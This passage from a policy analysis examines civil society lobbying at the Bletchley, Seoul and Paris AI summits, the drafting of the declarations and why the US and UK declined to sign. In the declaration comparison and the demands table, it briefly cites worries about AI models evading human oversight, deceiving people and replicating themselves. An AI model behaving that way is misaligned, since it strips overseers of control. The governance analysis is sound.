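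The comparison with 1955 is helpful, but it makes Paris look less hopeless than the rest of the commentary does. Paris was a meeting about benefits that both America and China attended, so by the same logic it could have done some good for safety if the technical experts had met officially rather than in hotels. The commentary does not mention that governments controlled nuclear technology in the 1950s, whereas private companies build the leading AI models. An exchange between state scientists would therefore leave out many of the people who know most.

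### CeSIA and Pause IA

CeSIA put much of its effort into teaching. In its founding announcement, it said its mission was to reduce AI risks by educating and informing people about the risks and their solutions. It had started the ML4Good bootcamps, intensive AI safety courses that others have since repeated about a dozen times around the world. It also taught accredited courses at the École normale supérieure, a top French university for mathematics and computer science, and in a leading master's programme. It said these were the first accredited AI safety courses in France.

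Teaching could not influence a summit a few months away, but it makes more sense as an answer to the "science fiction" remark. France recruits many of its engineers and senior officials from a small number of elite institutions, so if ministers' advisers dismiss loss of control as fiction, one remedy is to teach the people who will be advisers in ten years. It would take a long time to know whether this had worked.

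CeSIA has also commented, more sharply, on the summits themselves. After the New Delhi summit, its *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraints for AI") criticised the Indian declaration for listing governments' good intentions without binding anyone. Frontier-safety groups had made much the same complaint about the French text.

Pause IA, the French counterpart of PauseAI, wrote a long counter-report on France's national AI strategy, the policy behind the summit. Chappaz told deputies that the strategy dated from 2018 and that the summit had begun a new phase of it. The strategy was a good target because it included the data centres, training programmes and support for start-ups, which would have gone ahead in some form whatever the Paris Statement contained.

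Pause IA's goal leaves it little to bargain over. A ministry that is recruiting investors for data centres could accept a SaferAI proposal for better risk management without losing anything it cares about. It cannot accept even a partial halt to the most powerful systems without giving up some of the strategy's purpose. A counter-report was never likely to persuade the people who wrote the official plan, but it shows that the plan has an alternative and can give journalists and opposition deputies material to use against the government.

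On 6 February, the Future of Life Institute (2025) published a French version of its recommendations that opened by thanking Macron and Bouverot for hosting the summit and for putting a clear emphasis on action. Days later, before the summit ended, the institute was urging governments not to sign the summit declaration. Its president, Max Tegmark, told the Financial Times that Paris had "guillotined" the process begun at Bletchley.

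The French groups agreed that the summit should have dealt with extreme risks, but disagreed about how much of France's industrial ambition to accept. SaferAI accepted the wish for European champions and tried to attach conditions to it. CeSIA worked on educating future experts, which commits it to very little on industrial policy. Pause IA rejected the ambition, at least for the most powerful models.

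### The case for the turn

The French government had a respectable argument. Chappaz told the foreign affairs committee that AI would change societies too much for a few large companies to control its development, and that countries with no AI companies of their own should benefit too. France had therefore invited countries from around the world, not only those that build the best-known models. She also said Europe had to design AI, not just consume or regulate it, or it would depend on systems made elsewhere. Macron made the same point to business leaders when he urged them to buy European.

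Parts of this argument resemble the open letter that unions and digital-rights groups sent Sunak in 2023, which also complained about the power of a few corporations. It is compatible with safety, because a government with no advanced AI industry has little influence over how others build it. But it gives a country that is behind a reason to hurry, and Macron told investors that "accelerate" was exactly what France wanted to do. Chappaz promised to apply the EU's AI Act in a way that favoured innovation. She also described the Paris Statement as a commitment to control the use of algorithms in sensitive areas, which overstated what the signatories had agreed to. Jessica Galissaire of Renaissance Numérique told Davies that on fundamental rights they had "just committed to talking more".

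JD Vance gave his first speech abroad as American vice-president at the leaders' session on 11 February. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that nobody would win the future of AI by "handwringing about safety". He also said that the EU's Digital Services Act pushed American companies into censorship and that its data-protection law made the European market too complicated for small firms. He left before Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, spoke.

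Vance said that when a huge established company asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. Critics of Bletchley such as Mhairi Aitken had made a similar point in 2023, from a very different political position. Vance also promised American workers "a seat at the table" for major federal decisions on AI, but gave no details. The unions had used nearly the same words when they wrote to Sunak.

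An article published by eTrade for all, a partnership led by the UN's trade and development body, welcomed the speech as a turning point and the summit as "a triumph of clarity and purpose". Its case rests mostly on the Statement, in which governments wrote about jobs, consumer protection, market concentration and help for developing countries, and reinforced the role of the UN. On this reading, the large technology companies had little reason to be pleased.

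Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford, rejected the idea that safety advocacy was only a way of protecting established companies. He said the accusation was refuted by the success of DeepSeek, the Chinese company that had just matched leading American models at a fraction of the cost. This does not quite follow, because if safety rules were meant to keep newcomers out, DeepSeek shows only that they failed, and a company may still have hoped that they would work. The companies' conduct in Paris is better evidence against the accusation. Firms that supposedly gained from talk of danger dropped the subject as soon as the host did and went back to presenting products. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was an exception, and called the summit a "missed opportunity". Smaller companies such as Mistral also have an interest in the debate, since they gain when governments stop asking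 about safety frameworks.

Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University defended the turn on grounds of safety. In *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* (MacCarthy 2025), he argued that talk of human extinction had distracted governments from real risks from advanced models, such as help for amateurs making biological weapons, large-scale disinformation and new kinds of cyberattack. Policymakers, he wrote, had used the vague term "AI safety" for both extinction and these real risks, partly to keep the doomers happy. He welcomed the British institute's new name because it described what the staff did, and he wanted such testing to continue.

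MacCarthy is right that misuse and loss of control need separating, because people who doubt one risk often dismiss the other. But the Paris summit, which he praised, did not separate them. Misuse had been central to Bletchley's agenda, and in Paris both risks lost their place in the main hall. The pre-release tests he admired came from institutes founded around the time of Bletchley. He also overlooked the ministers' session on wider harms when he wrote that Seoul had left out almost everything except safety.

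### Rights groups got new subjects and disliked the result

The Paris summit had the wider agenda that rights and labour groups had asked for in 2023. Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp, who run AlgorithmWatch, a group in Germany and Switzerland that studies automated decisions, welcomed Current AI and were pleased that governments were finally discussing AI's environmental impact. In *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action*, Reporters Without Borders welcomed a reference to the integrity of information. Galissaire looked forward to the energy observatory.

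In *AI Action Summit in Paris*, Müller and Spielkamp objected to the message they heard in repeated announcements that Europe needed bigger models, bigger data centres and lighter rules, and need not worry about energy because France had clean nuclear power. They thought this copied the American approach when Europe could have offered an alternative. AlgorithmWatch declined to join the Coalition for Sustainable AI, which the French government launched at the summit, because its founding document contained no enforceable obligations. It instead joined a coalition of more than 100 civil society organisations.

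The eTrade article gives a very different account of the summit because it judged the text that governments signed, whereas Müller and Spielkamp judged the announcements and the money. These did not match the text, and the money has more effect on what anyone builds.

David Leslie, who directs ethics research at the Alan Turing Institute, thought that governments had failed on present harms too. Ó hÉigeartaigh, from the frontier-safety side, also wrote that delegates heard surprisingly little about these harms. This suggests that France did not simply side with rights groups against those worried about extreme risk. Investment replaced extreme risk as the subject, and present harms got a larger share of the Statement than of the summit.

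### Why France changed the subject

Reich attributed the turn to France's ambition to do more than regulate Californian companies, the movement for open-source AI, and the shock of DeepSeek. Others blamed Donald Trump's election or thought French officials did not believe in extreme risk.

Industrial policy came first and has the most evidence. France had run a national AI strategy since 2018 and spent €2.5 billion on it. By the time of the summit, the country had over 1,000 AI start-ups, which raised almost €2 billion in 2024. The best known was Mistral, which Cédric O, a former digital minister, had helped to found. Macron mentioned Mistral's new deal with Peugeot and Citroën in his speech. Open source also belongs under industrial policy, because Mistral releases models openly and Current AI was to fund tools for developing open models.

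In a less noticed remark, Chappaz explained that France had wanted the AI Act to regulate uses of AI and not the technology itself. The Seoul commitments instead set limits on a model's capabilities before anyone uses it. The French government had opposed this approach in the AI Act, so it was unlikely to celebrate it at the Paris summit.

Industrial ambition alone does not explain the shift in Paris, however, because Britain also wanted investment and Sunak still held a summit about catastrophic risks. French doubts about extreme risk explain some of the difference, and Bouverot was not alone in holding them. In late 2024 the French parliament's science office, in a report summary published by the Sénat, blamed science fiction for excessive hopes about AI and for fears that were not always justified.

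Not everyone in Paris shared these doubts. The foreign ministry acknowledged extreme risks in its memo. In the French government's *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), the prime minister, François Bayrou, presented a new national institute for evaluating AI and its security as necessary for trust. He called it the first in Europe, although Britain's was more than a year older. He also quoted the novelist Georges Bernanos, who had warned that obedience and irresponsibility would open the way to a civilisation of machines. So officials had more than one view to choose from, and the one that prevailed on stage was also the most convenient for a government looking for investors. Outsiders cannot tell whether the organisers chose it because they believed it or because it was convenient.

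Trump's victory in November 2024 came too late to explain the summit's programme. The public consultation had opened in September with a question about AI for the public good, and the summit's new name was already in use. The election better explains the mood in February, Vance's speech and perhaps some of the caution about the Statement's text. Ó hÉigeartaigh mentions a Times report that Washington did not want the Statement to refer to existential risk, the environment or the UN. The final text referred to the UN and energy, so the Americans did not get everything they reportedly asked for. The leaked draft, written ten days after Trump took office, already contained almost nothing on AI risk.

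DeepSeek's cheap model caused alarm later still, in late January 2025, about two weeks before the summit opened. It probably helped Macron's claim that France was "back in the race", because it suggested that a country without American budgets could compete. But it cannot explain the summit's programme, which had existed for months, and investors had probably begun arranging the €109 billion before then.

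It is plausible that France chose the summit's subject in 2024 for industrial reasons, when most of the officials involved were not worried about catastrophe, and that events in the last three months before the summit removed the pressure to compromise. If Washington had still wanted a strong safety session in February 2025, the French would have had a diplomatic reason to hold one.

### Choices for an advocate when the host has moved on

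Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that the safety community came to Paris expecting France to respect the process begun at Bletchley even if French priorities had changed, and he admits that he was among those who underestimated how fast politics was moving. The summit's name, themes and consultation question had all been public since the autumn. Advocates who take such signs at face value gain several months and can drop requests that assume the old agenda.

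Campaigners can use those months to find the part of the new programme closest to the old subject, which in Paris was the trust theme. They could have made a modest request, such as an hour in the main hall for Bengio's report, or a meeting where each Seoul signatory reported in five minutes. The foreign ministry had already written in a memo that extreme risks belonged under trust, and campaigners could have quoted it. The government might still have refused, but it would have been harder to dismiss the request as science fiction.

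SaferAI restated safety in terms the host already valued. Ó hÉigeartaigh recommends using "security" in a similar way, because a narrow focus on the most advanced models would place fewer demands on the rest of the economy and might be acceptable even to Vance's government. The renaming in London suggests that this can help an institution survive. But MacCarthy, who liked the new name, worried that bias would disappear along with existential risk. Frontier-safety groups that adopt the language of security may protect their own issue but lose the support of rights groups.

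Safety groups could also have worked directly with the rights groups. AlgorithmWatch and Pause IA both objected, for different reasons, to a race for ever larger models that would benefit a handful of companies. Macron was offering investors sites, electricity and quicker permits, and the groups might have asked together that any company receiving this help publish its energy use and its safety framework. This would not have satisfied anyone who wants a halt, but it would have put a condition on the investment, which was the part of the summit that governments cared about most.

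Advocates can most easily oppose a summit openly once they have little left to lose. The Future of Life Institute waited until the final week to do so, which preserved its access while it still had some chance of influencing the organisers. However, a host who has just read a polite letter may be surprised by public criticism and discount it. Pause IA had no access to protect, so it could be blunt from the beginning. A cause can benefit from having both kinds of group, provided that the blunt ones do not make officials unwilling to meet the others.

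An advocate can also stop contesting the summit's focus on investment and spend the time where rules are being written. In February 2025 that meant Brussels, where officials were still drafting the Code of Practice, and the new French institute, which needed staff, a budget and a clear task. Neither offered the summit's publicity, but the institute would still be testing AI systems after the summit ended, and a group of SaferAI's size could reasonably expect someone there to read its work.

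## Getting commitments into the summit declarations

Some groups tried to influence the declarations that governments sign at each summit. The declarations are not binding, and governments have dropped promises from one text to the next without penalty. But campaigners can quote a signed sentence back to a minister for years, and diplomats often start new drafts from wording their governments have already accepted.

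### How governments agreed the Paris text

The French hosts did not publish drafts of the Paris Statement, but the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) records how the EU handled them. On 19 November 2024 the European Commission told member states that it intended to endorse whatever statements came out of the summit. On 2 December the Council, which represents the member states, authorised the Commission to negotiate. The Commission showed drafts to a working party of national officials on 14, 21 and 31 January and invited written comments. On 4 February it submitted a final version revised in response.

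After that, governments could do little except accept or refuse the text, because changing a sentence would have meant going back to the French and to everyone else. In the Council of the European Union's *Written Procedure to approve the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), dated 5 February, officials asked each government to answer yes or no by noon the next day. They extended the deadline by a few hours, and every government had agreed by 19:09 on 6 February, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). A government could still opt out of an initiative. Italy attached a note that it would decide later whether to join the public-interest AI platform, because there were too few details about it, and it is not among the platform's nine founding members.

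An outside group therefore had its best chance before the end of January. *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* describes the summit's working group on governance, which Singh and Verdier chaired for India and France. The group included 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations, and met for seven months to look for points of consensus and map the field. The ten civil society organisations therefore had early input into a map of AI governance, but not into a draft declaration.

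Advocates had another opportunity in the weeks before the Commission got its mandate, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) sent its interim recommendations to Paris in late November, at about the right time. In January, a group in Berlin or Warsaw with a contact in the right ministry could have asked officials to comment on a particular sentence, but it needed to see the draft first. The Council marked its papers "LIMITE", which restricts their circulation.

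### Bletchley, Seoul and Paris compared

The first three summits produced four main texts, two of them at Seoul. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a short declaration there on 21 May 2024, with an annex on safety science. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer and more specific statement.

The table compares *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023), both Seoul texts in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Government, 2024), and the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (AI Action Summit, 2025). The French president's office released the 2025 statement on the last day of the Paris summit.

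| Subject | Bletchley | Seoul, leaders | Seoul, ministers | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme risk | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Only a "broad range of risks" | "severe risks", such as help with chemical or biological weapons | Nothing |
| Loss of control | "unintended issues of control" | Nothing | Models able "to evade human oversight" | Nothing |
| Risk thresholds | Nothing; "risk-based policies" | A note of the companies' commitments | A plan "to identify thresholds" before Paris | A note of earlier "voluntary commitments" |
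| Testing | Developers' responsibility to test; better public testing tools | A network of safety institutes, perhaps with joint evaluations | "credible external evaluations"; shared testing guidelines | Nothing, apart from support for "audit" projects |
| Next steps | A research network; another meeting in 2024 | A third summit in France | Proposals on thresholds; further scientific reports | A list of other AI meetings |
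| Rights | Human rights, fairness, bias and privacy, among others | "human rights, fundamental freedoms and privacy" | Privacy, human rights, benefits for vulnerable groups | Human rights, gender equality, consumer protection |
| Work | Employment, as one area where AI is already in use | Nothing | Retraining; a lighter burden on employees | Observatories on jobs; "social dialogue" |

The Seoul ministers gave the fullest account of loss of control, although Bletchley is better known for addressing it. They described models that might get around safeguards, deceive people, or carry out "autonomous replication and adaptation" without human permission. ARC Evals, the project that became METR, had introduced that phrase in 2023 for a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles.

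The more precisely worded texts had fewer signatories. China signed at Bletchley and in Paris, but at Seoul it joined the ministers' discussion without signing. The United States signed at Bletchley and Seoul but refused in Paris. Of the four texts, both countries signed only the Bletchley Declaration, which addresses control in a single vague clause. No host has yet produced the detailed declaration, signed by both countries, that some frontier-safety groups want.

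The Bletchley declaration was more specific about rights than the Paris text, which is awkward for groups that thought Bletchley had ignored them. It named bias, fairness, accountability, privacy and data protection, and affirmed "the necessity and urgency of addressing them". None of those five terms appears in the Paris text. The Bletchley signatories conceded little by listing these issues, since they left the work mostly to existing international bodies, but the 2023 text is still more useful for privacy campaigners to quote.

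Unions got more from the Paris summit. For the first time, governments gave jobs their own paragraph in the declaration, and they mentioned "social dialogue", the European term for talks between unions, employers and governments. They did not mention dismissal by algorithm, the first complaint in the unions' 2023 letter.

### The Seoul promise on thresholds

The companies at Seoul promised to set their own risk thresholds. Ministers there promised that governments would help identify shared thresholds and define the capabilities that could create severe risks.

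Governments did not keep their promise on shared risk thresholds, which would have let outsiders compare a company's threshold with a public standard. The ministers had worded the promise cautiously, saying they planned to collaborate with companies, academics and civil society "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. A government could meet that commitment by taking part in a few meetings. The UK government's press release was bolder, reporting that countries were agreeing for the first time "to develop shared risk thresholds". Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, went further and said that countries would collaborate to set them.

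Ministers did not name anyone to write the proposals or receive them. Some work went on at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and Bello wanted the French to connect its thresholds project with the EU's Code of Practice. In Paris, governments commended the earlier summits and noted "the voluntary commitments launched there", a phrase that fits the companies' promises better than the ministers'.

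France is the obvious country to blame, since it had signed at Seoul and then ran the summit where the proposals on thresholds were due. But 21 of the 27 countries whose ministers promised those proposals are on the first list of signatories to the Paris text, which doesn't mention thresholds, and any of them could have asked for a sentence on the subject. South Korea, which had chaired the Seoul meeting with the UK, signed in Paris.

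### Following six demands into the Paris Statement

An outsider can judge a campaign's effect on a declaration by writing each demand in one sentence, dating it, and comparing it with the nearest wording in the final text. The demands here come from detailed lists that FLI and the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, published before the Paris summit.

The think tank CFG made the more technical case in *AI risk thresholds*. It quoted the Seoul ministers' promise and asked governments to start acting on it. It noted that regulators of nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines already work with international risk thresholds. It accepted that the science of AI risk was immature, but said that expert judgement had been used to set interim limits in radiology and food safety until better measurements arrived.

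CFG proposed interim thresholds for AI based on two kinds of warning sign, a model's abilities and the amount of computing used to train it. The abilities included helping to make biological agents, copying itself and improving its own code. For computing, the EU's AI Act has a threshold of 10²⁵ calculations, and an American executive order had one of 10²⁶. CFG also wanted shared definitions of terms such as "frontier AI" and "control", and a national AI regulator in every participating country by the end of 2025.

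| Demand | Nearest wording in the Statement | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Red lines on replication or self-improvement, power seeking, weapons, cyberattacks and deception (FLI) | Nothing | None |
| International risk thresholds, beginning with interim ones (CFG) | Nothing | None |
| Independent verification of AI systems (FLI) | Support for projects on "audit" through the public-interest platform | Faint |
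| Publication of companies' safety frameworks well before the summit (FLI) | "we note the voluntary commitments launched there" | Faint |
| Naming the next hosts, with Singapore a strong candidate (FLI) | No mention of another summit in the series | None |
| An AI foundation with a fund for small public-interest models (FLI) | A "Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator" | Close |

Calling either of these even a faint match is generous. The platform's audit projects offer technical help to those who want it, whereas FLI wanted the leading companies to commit to outside checks. Noting a promise is also much less than asking companies to publish their frameworks in time for scrutiny.

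FLI probably had little to do with the close match, since French advisers had proposed such a fund before FLI did, and a host that adopts only one of six demands tends to choose one it already favored.

Dates can rule out some claims of influence. FLI published its final recommendations on 6 February, the day EU governments finished approving the text, so only the November version could have had any effect. Claims of influence are also weak when the demand came from governments in the first place. CFG was asking ministers to repeat their own words, so it could not have claimed much credit if governments had put thresholds into the Paris Statement.

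Unusual wording is better evidence of outside influence than common wording. Few diplomats would come up with the phrase "autonomous replication and adaptation", so its appearance at Seoul suggests that ARC Evals' ideas had reached the people drafting the statement. Those ideas may have come through company frameworks, the UK's safety institute or the scientific report, none of which required anyone to lobby a minister. The strongest evidence would be two dated drafts showing that a sentence changed after a group asked for the change. Groups that brief a delegation should keep their submissions and any drafts they see, because nobody else is likely to keep them together.

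A demand left out of the declaration had not necessarily failed. By the end of the Paris summit, observers expected India to host the next one, so a successor was likely regardless of the Statement, though it was not the one FLI had suggested. Companies could also have accepted outside verification without a government statement. Thresholds were different because CFG wanted a joint commitment from states, and the declaration was the natural place for it.

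### The leaked draft

In the week before the Paris summit, the newsletter Transformer published the full draft declaration, dated 30 January, which it had received from several sources. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI called it "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk" and a wasted chance to build on Bletchley and Seoul. Stuart Russell, who had helped FLI with its Paris events, said the draft's failure to address catastrophic risks was "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". An anonymous expert wanted governments to at least declare that they would prepare for companies building artificial general intelligence within a few years.

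The Future Society was less critical. Its director, Nick Moës, called the energy observatory an "important step forward" that matched what the organisation had heard in the expert consultation, and he thought the public-interest platform promising. He also wanted stronger international efforts against systemic risks and harms to particular groups. The Future Society had run the consultation in partnership with the summit, so it had more reason than ControlAI to see its own work reflected in the result.

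The Ada Lovelace Institute criticised the declaration when the summit opened on 10 February. In UKTN's *Paris AI summit declaration 'not strong enough' says Lovelace Institute*, it said the text lacked the safety commitments of earlier summits and had no tools for holding technology companies accountable for harm. It also wanted governments to invest in alternatives so that the public would not pay "extortionate rent to a few large companies for a generation". Although this was a rights group's objection, it overlapped with ControlAI's, as both wanted governments to place obligations on developers.

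This criticism came too late to change much. The last EU working party on the text had met on 31 January, before the leak appeared, and the Commission submitted its final version on 4 February. The French government did not respond to Transformer's request for comment.

After the summit, Transformer reported that the final Statement was identical to the leaked draft. A line-by-line comparison found only two differences. The signed version has "over 100" countries where the draft had "XX", and it has three footnotes that the published draft lacks. The footnotes restrict the Statement to civilian uses of AI, list the platform's founding members and refer to a United Nations process on the information society. Both versions contain the grammatical slip "We take notes of efforts".

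The version that EU delegations received on 7 February, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), has a different sentence there, in which signatories report that they "have worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". That mapping was the job of the working group with ten civil society members. Either two versions were circulating at once, or someone changed the sentence and later changed it back, so the text was not completely fixed after 30 January. The one known change concerned the working group's map, which the published Statement does not mention. The wording on extreme risk, the subject of most of the criticism, did not change.

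### Why the United States and Britain refused to sign

The American government gave no formal reasons for declining to sign. CSIS reported that the administration disliked the text's emphasis on multilateral bodies, inclusivity, diversity and the environment, and Vance's speech is consistent with that account. After reading the leaked text, Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK's AI Safety Institute, had told Transformer that signing such a text would not be in the new administration's interests, and that if Washington declined, London should "strongly consider" declining too.

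Britain declined to sign, and ministers gave much the same explanation for months. A spokesperson said that the government agreed with much of the text but that it "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025) reports that Downing Street also said the declaration did not reflect the government's position on "opportunity and security", and denied any link with the American refusal. Feryal Clark, the AI minister, told Figueiredo and Hersey (2025) of the regulatory news service MLex that there were areas "we didn't quite agree with". In a written answer in March, published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), she said that Britain had "worked hard to agree text" balancing opportunity with security.

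The government would not identify the words it objected to. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC it was "difficult to pinpoint what exactly in that statement the government disagrees with" (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). Baroness Kramer, a Liberal Democrat, asked in the House of Lords on 29 April which words ministers had wanted removed. The science minister, Lord Vallance, offered to write to her with "the precise details" (Parallel Parliament's *AI* (2025)). In July, a letter from a different minister to another peer repeated the February explanation (Twycross, 2025).

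On one reading, the British government's stated reason for not signing the Paris declaration was its real one. Britain had started the series with a summit on dangerous capabilities, and the Paris text has nothing on them. The footnote on civilian use does not justify the omission, since criminals can misuse a civilian model and the Bletchley declaration had covered that. Clark's account also implies that British negotiators asked for changes and did not get them. However, an earlier British government had signed the Seoul leaders' declaration, which also has little on extreme risk, although it came with an annex on safety research and a strong ministerial statement followed the next day.

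A competing explanation, which Figueiredo and Hersey reported as speculation on the day, is that the British government wanted to please Washington. Starmer's government had good reasons to avoid a quarrel with a president three weeks into his term, and Bradley had publicly recommended following the American lead. But it signed a separate agreement on sustainability at the same summit, so it was not simply copying American objections. Vance's speech did not trigger the refusal, because Politico's sources were already predicting it on Monday, the day before he spoke, though the government may well have known by then what the Americans would do.

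The two readings are compatible. A government with real but modest objections might have signed if the Americans had, as governments often do with non-binding texts they find weak. Kramer's question was the right one for telling the readings apart. The official explanation would look much stronger if Britain had asked for a sentence on testing or misuse, and more like a pretext if it had mainly asked the French to remove words such as "inclusive".

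Some safety advocates were pleased that neither the United States nor Britain had signed the Statement. Among them was Peter Wildeford, an AI analyst and forecaster, who wrote in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* that the Statement was full of platitudes and made too much of AI's energy use. He pointed out that it left out the Bletchley passage on misuse and control, which France had signed. He also found Britain's explanation for not signing apt, because he thought the whole purpose of the summit was to work out where AI was heading and how to govern it.

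Wildeford's argument fits the British refusal, if ministers meant what they said, but it fits the American one poorly, because a text rewritten to satisfy Washington would have had less about the environment and the United Nations and probably nothing more about losing control of AI. He also blamed the Statement for splitting the countries that had met at Bletchley, and he was right about the scale of the split. Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the Philippines had signed at Bletchley and are also missing from the first Paris list.

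The claim that FLI urged governments not to sign rests mainly on a CSIS commentary, according to which FLI found the declaration extremely vague and lacking in ambition. This fits Max Tegmark's angry remarks to the Financial Times. FLI's own recommendations of 6 February do not discuss signing, so FLI must have decided on the call late or kept it out of its formal letter to Macron. There is little reason to think the call swayed the American or British government. The Americans wanted less of what was in the text, and the British had been negotiating over it for weeks.

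Unlike FLI, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact argued in *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025) that staying out damaged the country's standing. A group may prefer its government to sign a weak text if it wants a voice in later drafts, but will prefer a refusal if it thinks weak texts let governments pretend to act. The refusals did not lead to a second draft.

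### How many signed in Paris

Published counts of the Statement's signatories range from 58 to 64, depending on the source and what it includes. The list that the French president's office released on 11 February has 73 numbered entries, of which the first 58 are states. Estonia appears twice, so the list actually contains 57 states, including the Vatican, and 15 organisations.

- **58 countries.** The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) uses this figure, as do Figueiredo and Hersey. It probably comes from the numbering and includes the second Estonia.
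- **60.** The Law Gazette reports 60 national governments plus the EU and the African Union. More likely 60 is the total with those two bodies already in it.
- **61.** CSIS counts countries and regional blocs together. This could include a late signature, since the French said on the day that more countries might still join, according to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025).
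- **64.** HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives this number, which matches the first 64 lines of the list, down to the Council of Europe.

Of the 57 states, 27 are members of the EU, which had approved the text together the week before.

Some of the remaining signatories are not governmental bodies. At Bletchley and Seoul only governments and the EU had signed. In Paris the Center for Democracy and Technology, one of the rights groups on the Bletchley guest list, signed the Statement. So did the Partnership on AI, the AI company Hugging Face and BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations. No frontier-safety group signed. The charities that signed endorsed a text whose wording on risk had not changed since at least 30 January. The only risk it named for further work was the one AI poses to "information integrity".

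## Fringe events, counter-summits and street protests

Groups without a seat at a summit can hold their own events nearby or protest outside. At Bletchley and Paris, some groups held events to feed ideas into the official meeting, and others to talk with fellow experts. French rights groups and unions rejected the terms on which governments were discussing AI, while PauseAI wanted governments to discuss extinction. Success should be measured differently for each purpose, because a conference meant to advise ministers has failed if they never hear of it, but a counter-summit they ignore may still have done everything its organisers wanted.

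### London in the week of Bletchley

The AI Fringe ran from 30 October to 3 November 2023. AIhub's *AI Fringe* (2023) describes events across London and the rest of the UK, with a different theme each day and the main talks at the British Library. The organisers worked independently of the government and wanted to widen the conversation beyond frontier AI, but they did not oppose the summit. The AI Fringe's 2024 report listed 24 partners, including Google DeepMind, Accenture and Barclays as well as the Ada Lovelace Institute and Mozilla. Four of them, including the British Academy and techUK, were also official partners in the government's pre-summit events.

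This mix probably made it easier for officials to come. The DRCF, which coordinates British digital regulators, sent its chief executive to a panel with senior staff from the competition, communications, financial and data-protection regulators (DRCF, 2023). Government representatives also attended an evening on AI and research integrity, which drew around 180 people (Digital Science, *FuturePub London*, 2023). The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which had briefed Downing Street on frontier AI that summer, provided a speaker on biotechnology and thought the Fringe did a good job of representing a wider range of views. Extreme risk was therefore on the programme, alongside work, law and democracy.

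The Fringe's claim to have influenced policy is modest. In the foreword to their report, the organisers said they were encouraged that the government's response to its white paper consultation reflected some issues from the week, such as bias, privacy and skills. But over 400 individuals and organisations had answered that consultation, according to City AM's *Why the next part of the Government's AI safety plan*, and these were ordinary subjects for them to raise. The main request in the Fringe report's civil society chapter was a law giving regulators the power to demand information about AI systems and enforce their decisions, which the foreword does not list among the points the government took up.

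For Seoul, the Fringe shrank to half a day at the British Library in June 2024, after the summit, so its speakers could only hope to influence Paris. The Open Data Institute sent its head of global policy, Resham Kotecha, who said that Bletchley had not done enough to include a wide range of voices and that outside groups still had to convene people themselves (ODI, 2024).

The AI and Society Forum, held on 31 October 2023 at the Wellcome Collection in London, was more openly critical. It was an "unconference", a meeting whose participants help to set the programme, and its slogan was about making AI work for eight billion people, "not eight billionaires". The three groups behind the open letter to Sunak were due to speak there. *What would an alternative AI Summit look like?* (Freeguard, 2023) describes a 45-minute workshop in which Connected by Data asked people to design a different Bletchley.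 Participants started from twelve problems listed by a House of Commons committee, from bias and privacy to existential risk, and then added their own.

The five themes that won the participants' vote were all additions to the committee's list: people power, equity, democracy, regulatory capture and economic growth. Existential risk was not chosen, which was unsurprising for this group, but neither were bias, privacy and the effect on jobs, although the open letter had emphasised such harms. Participants thought the committee's list focused on things rather than people. They wanted to discuss who makes the decisions, and their proposals included a treaty on regulatory standards and treating computing power as a basic utility.

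The exercise made critics propose an alternative to the official agenda, which is harder than saying what it lacks. Freeguard's team also told participants to plan the work before and after their imaginary summits, because the event is only part of a process. The workshop took place the day before Bletchley opened, too late to be part of that process. One participant, asked for a five-word lesson, offered "AI discussions dangerously polarised".

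### The People's Panel on AI

Connected by Data also brought members of the public to the Fringe. It gathered 11 people, chosen at random from across England, many of whom had never discussed AI before. A professional facilitation company, Hopkins Van Mil, ran their discussions, with support from the Mozilla Foundation and the Ada Lovelace Institute among others. Over four days the panel attended selected Fringe sessions, questioned experts, tried out generative AI tools and followed the summit from outside. By the Friday they had agreed on seven recommendations:

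- a global governing body for AI that includes citizens and the Global South
- a British system of governance with citizens at the heart of decisions
- education about AI across society, covering risks such as addiction to social media
- training for workers, perhaps from a fund that employers pay into
- a continued national conversation, with the panel itself kept on
- collaboration on a vision of AI that serves human needs
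- openness at all times, for example through a "black box flight recorder" for AI models

The flight recorder would be a tamper-proof record that protects a company's secrets but that investigators can open when something goes wrong. It is the most original item on the list, and a frontier-safety group could support it as easily as a union could. Loss of control does not appear in the recommendations by name. The panel's red lines covered inequality, profiling, personal data and the replacement of human contact.

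The AI Fringe acknowledges that no one group can speak for the whole public, and a panel of eleven is not statistically representative. The organisers also chose the sessions and the experts, and the panel might have asked for other things if it had spent the week with the safety researchers at Bletchley. Still, the panel did not simply repeat the organisers' worries. According to one facilitator, several members left less fearful of AI and more positive about it because they had got past the hype. One member asked AI experts on stage whether they were "approaching this the wrong way around" by starting from technology rather than from what is good for society.

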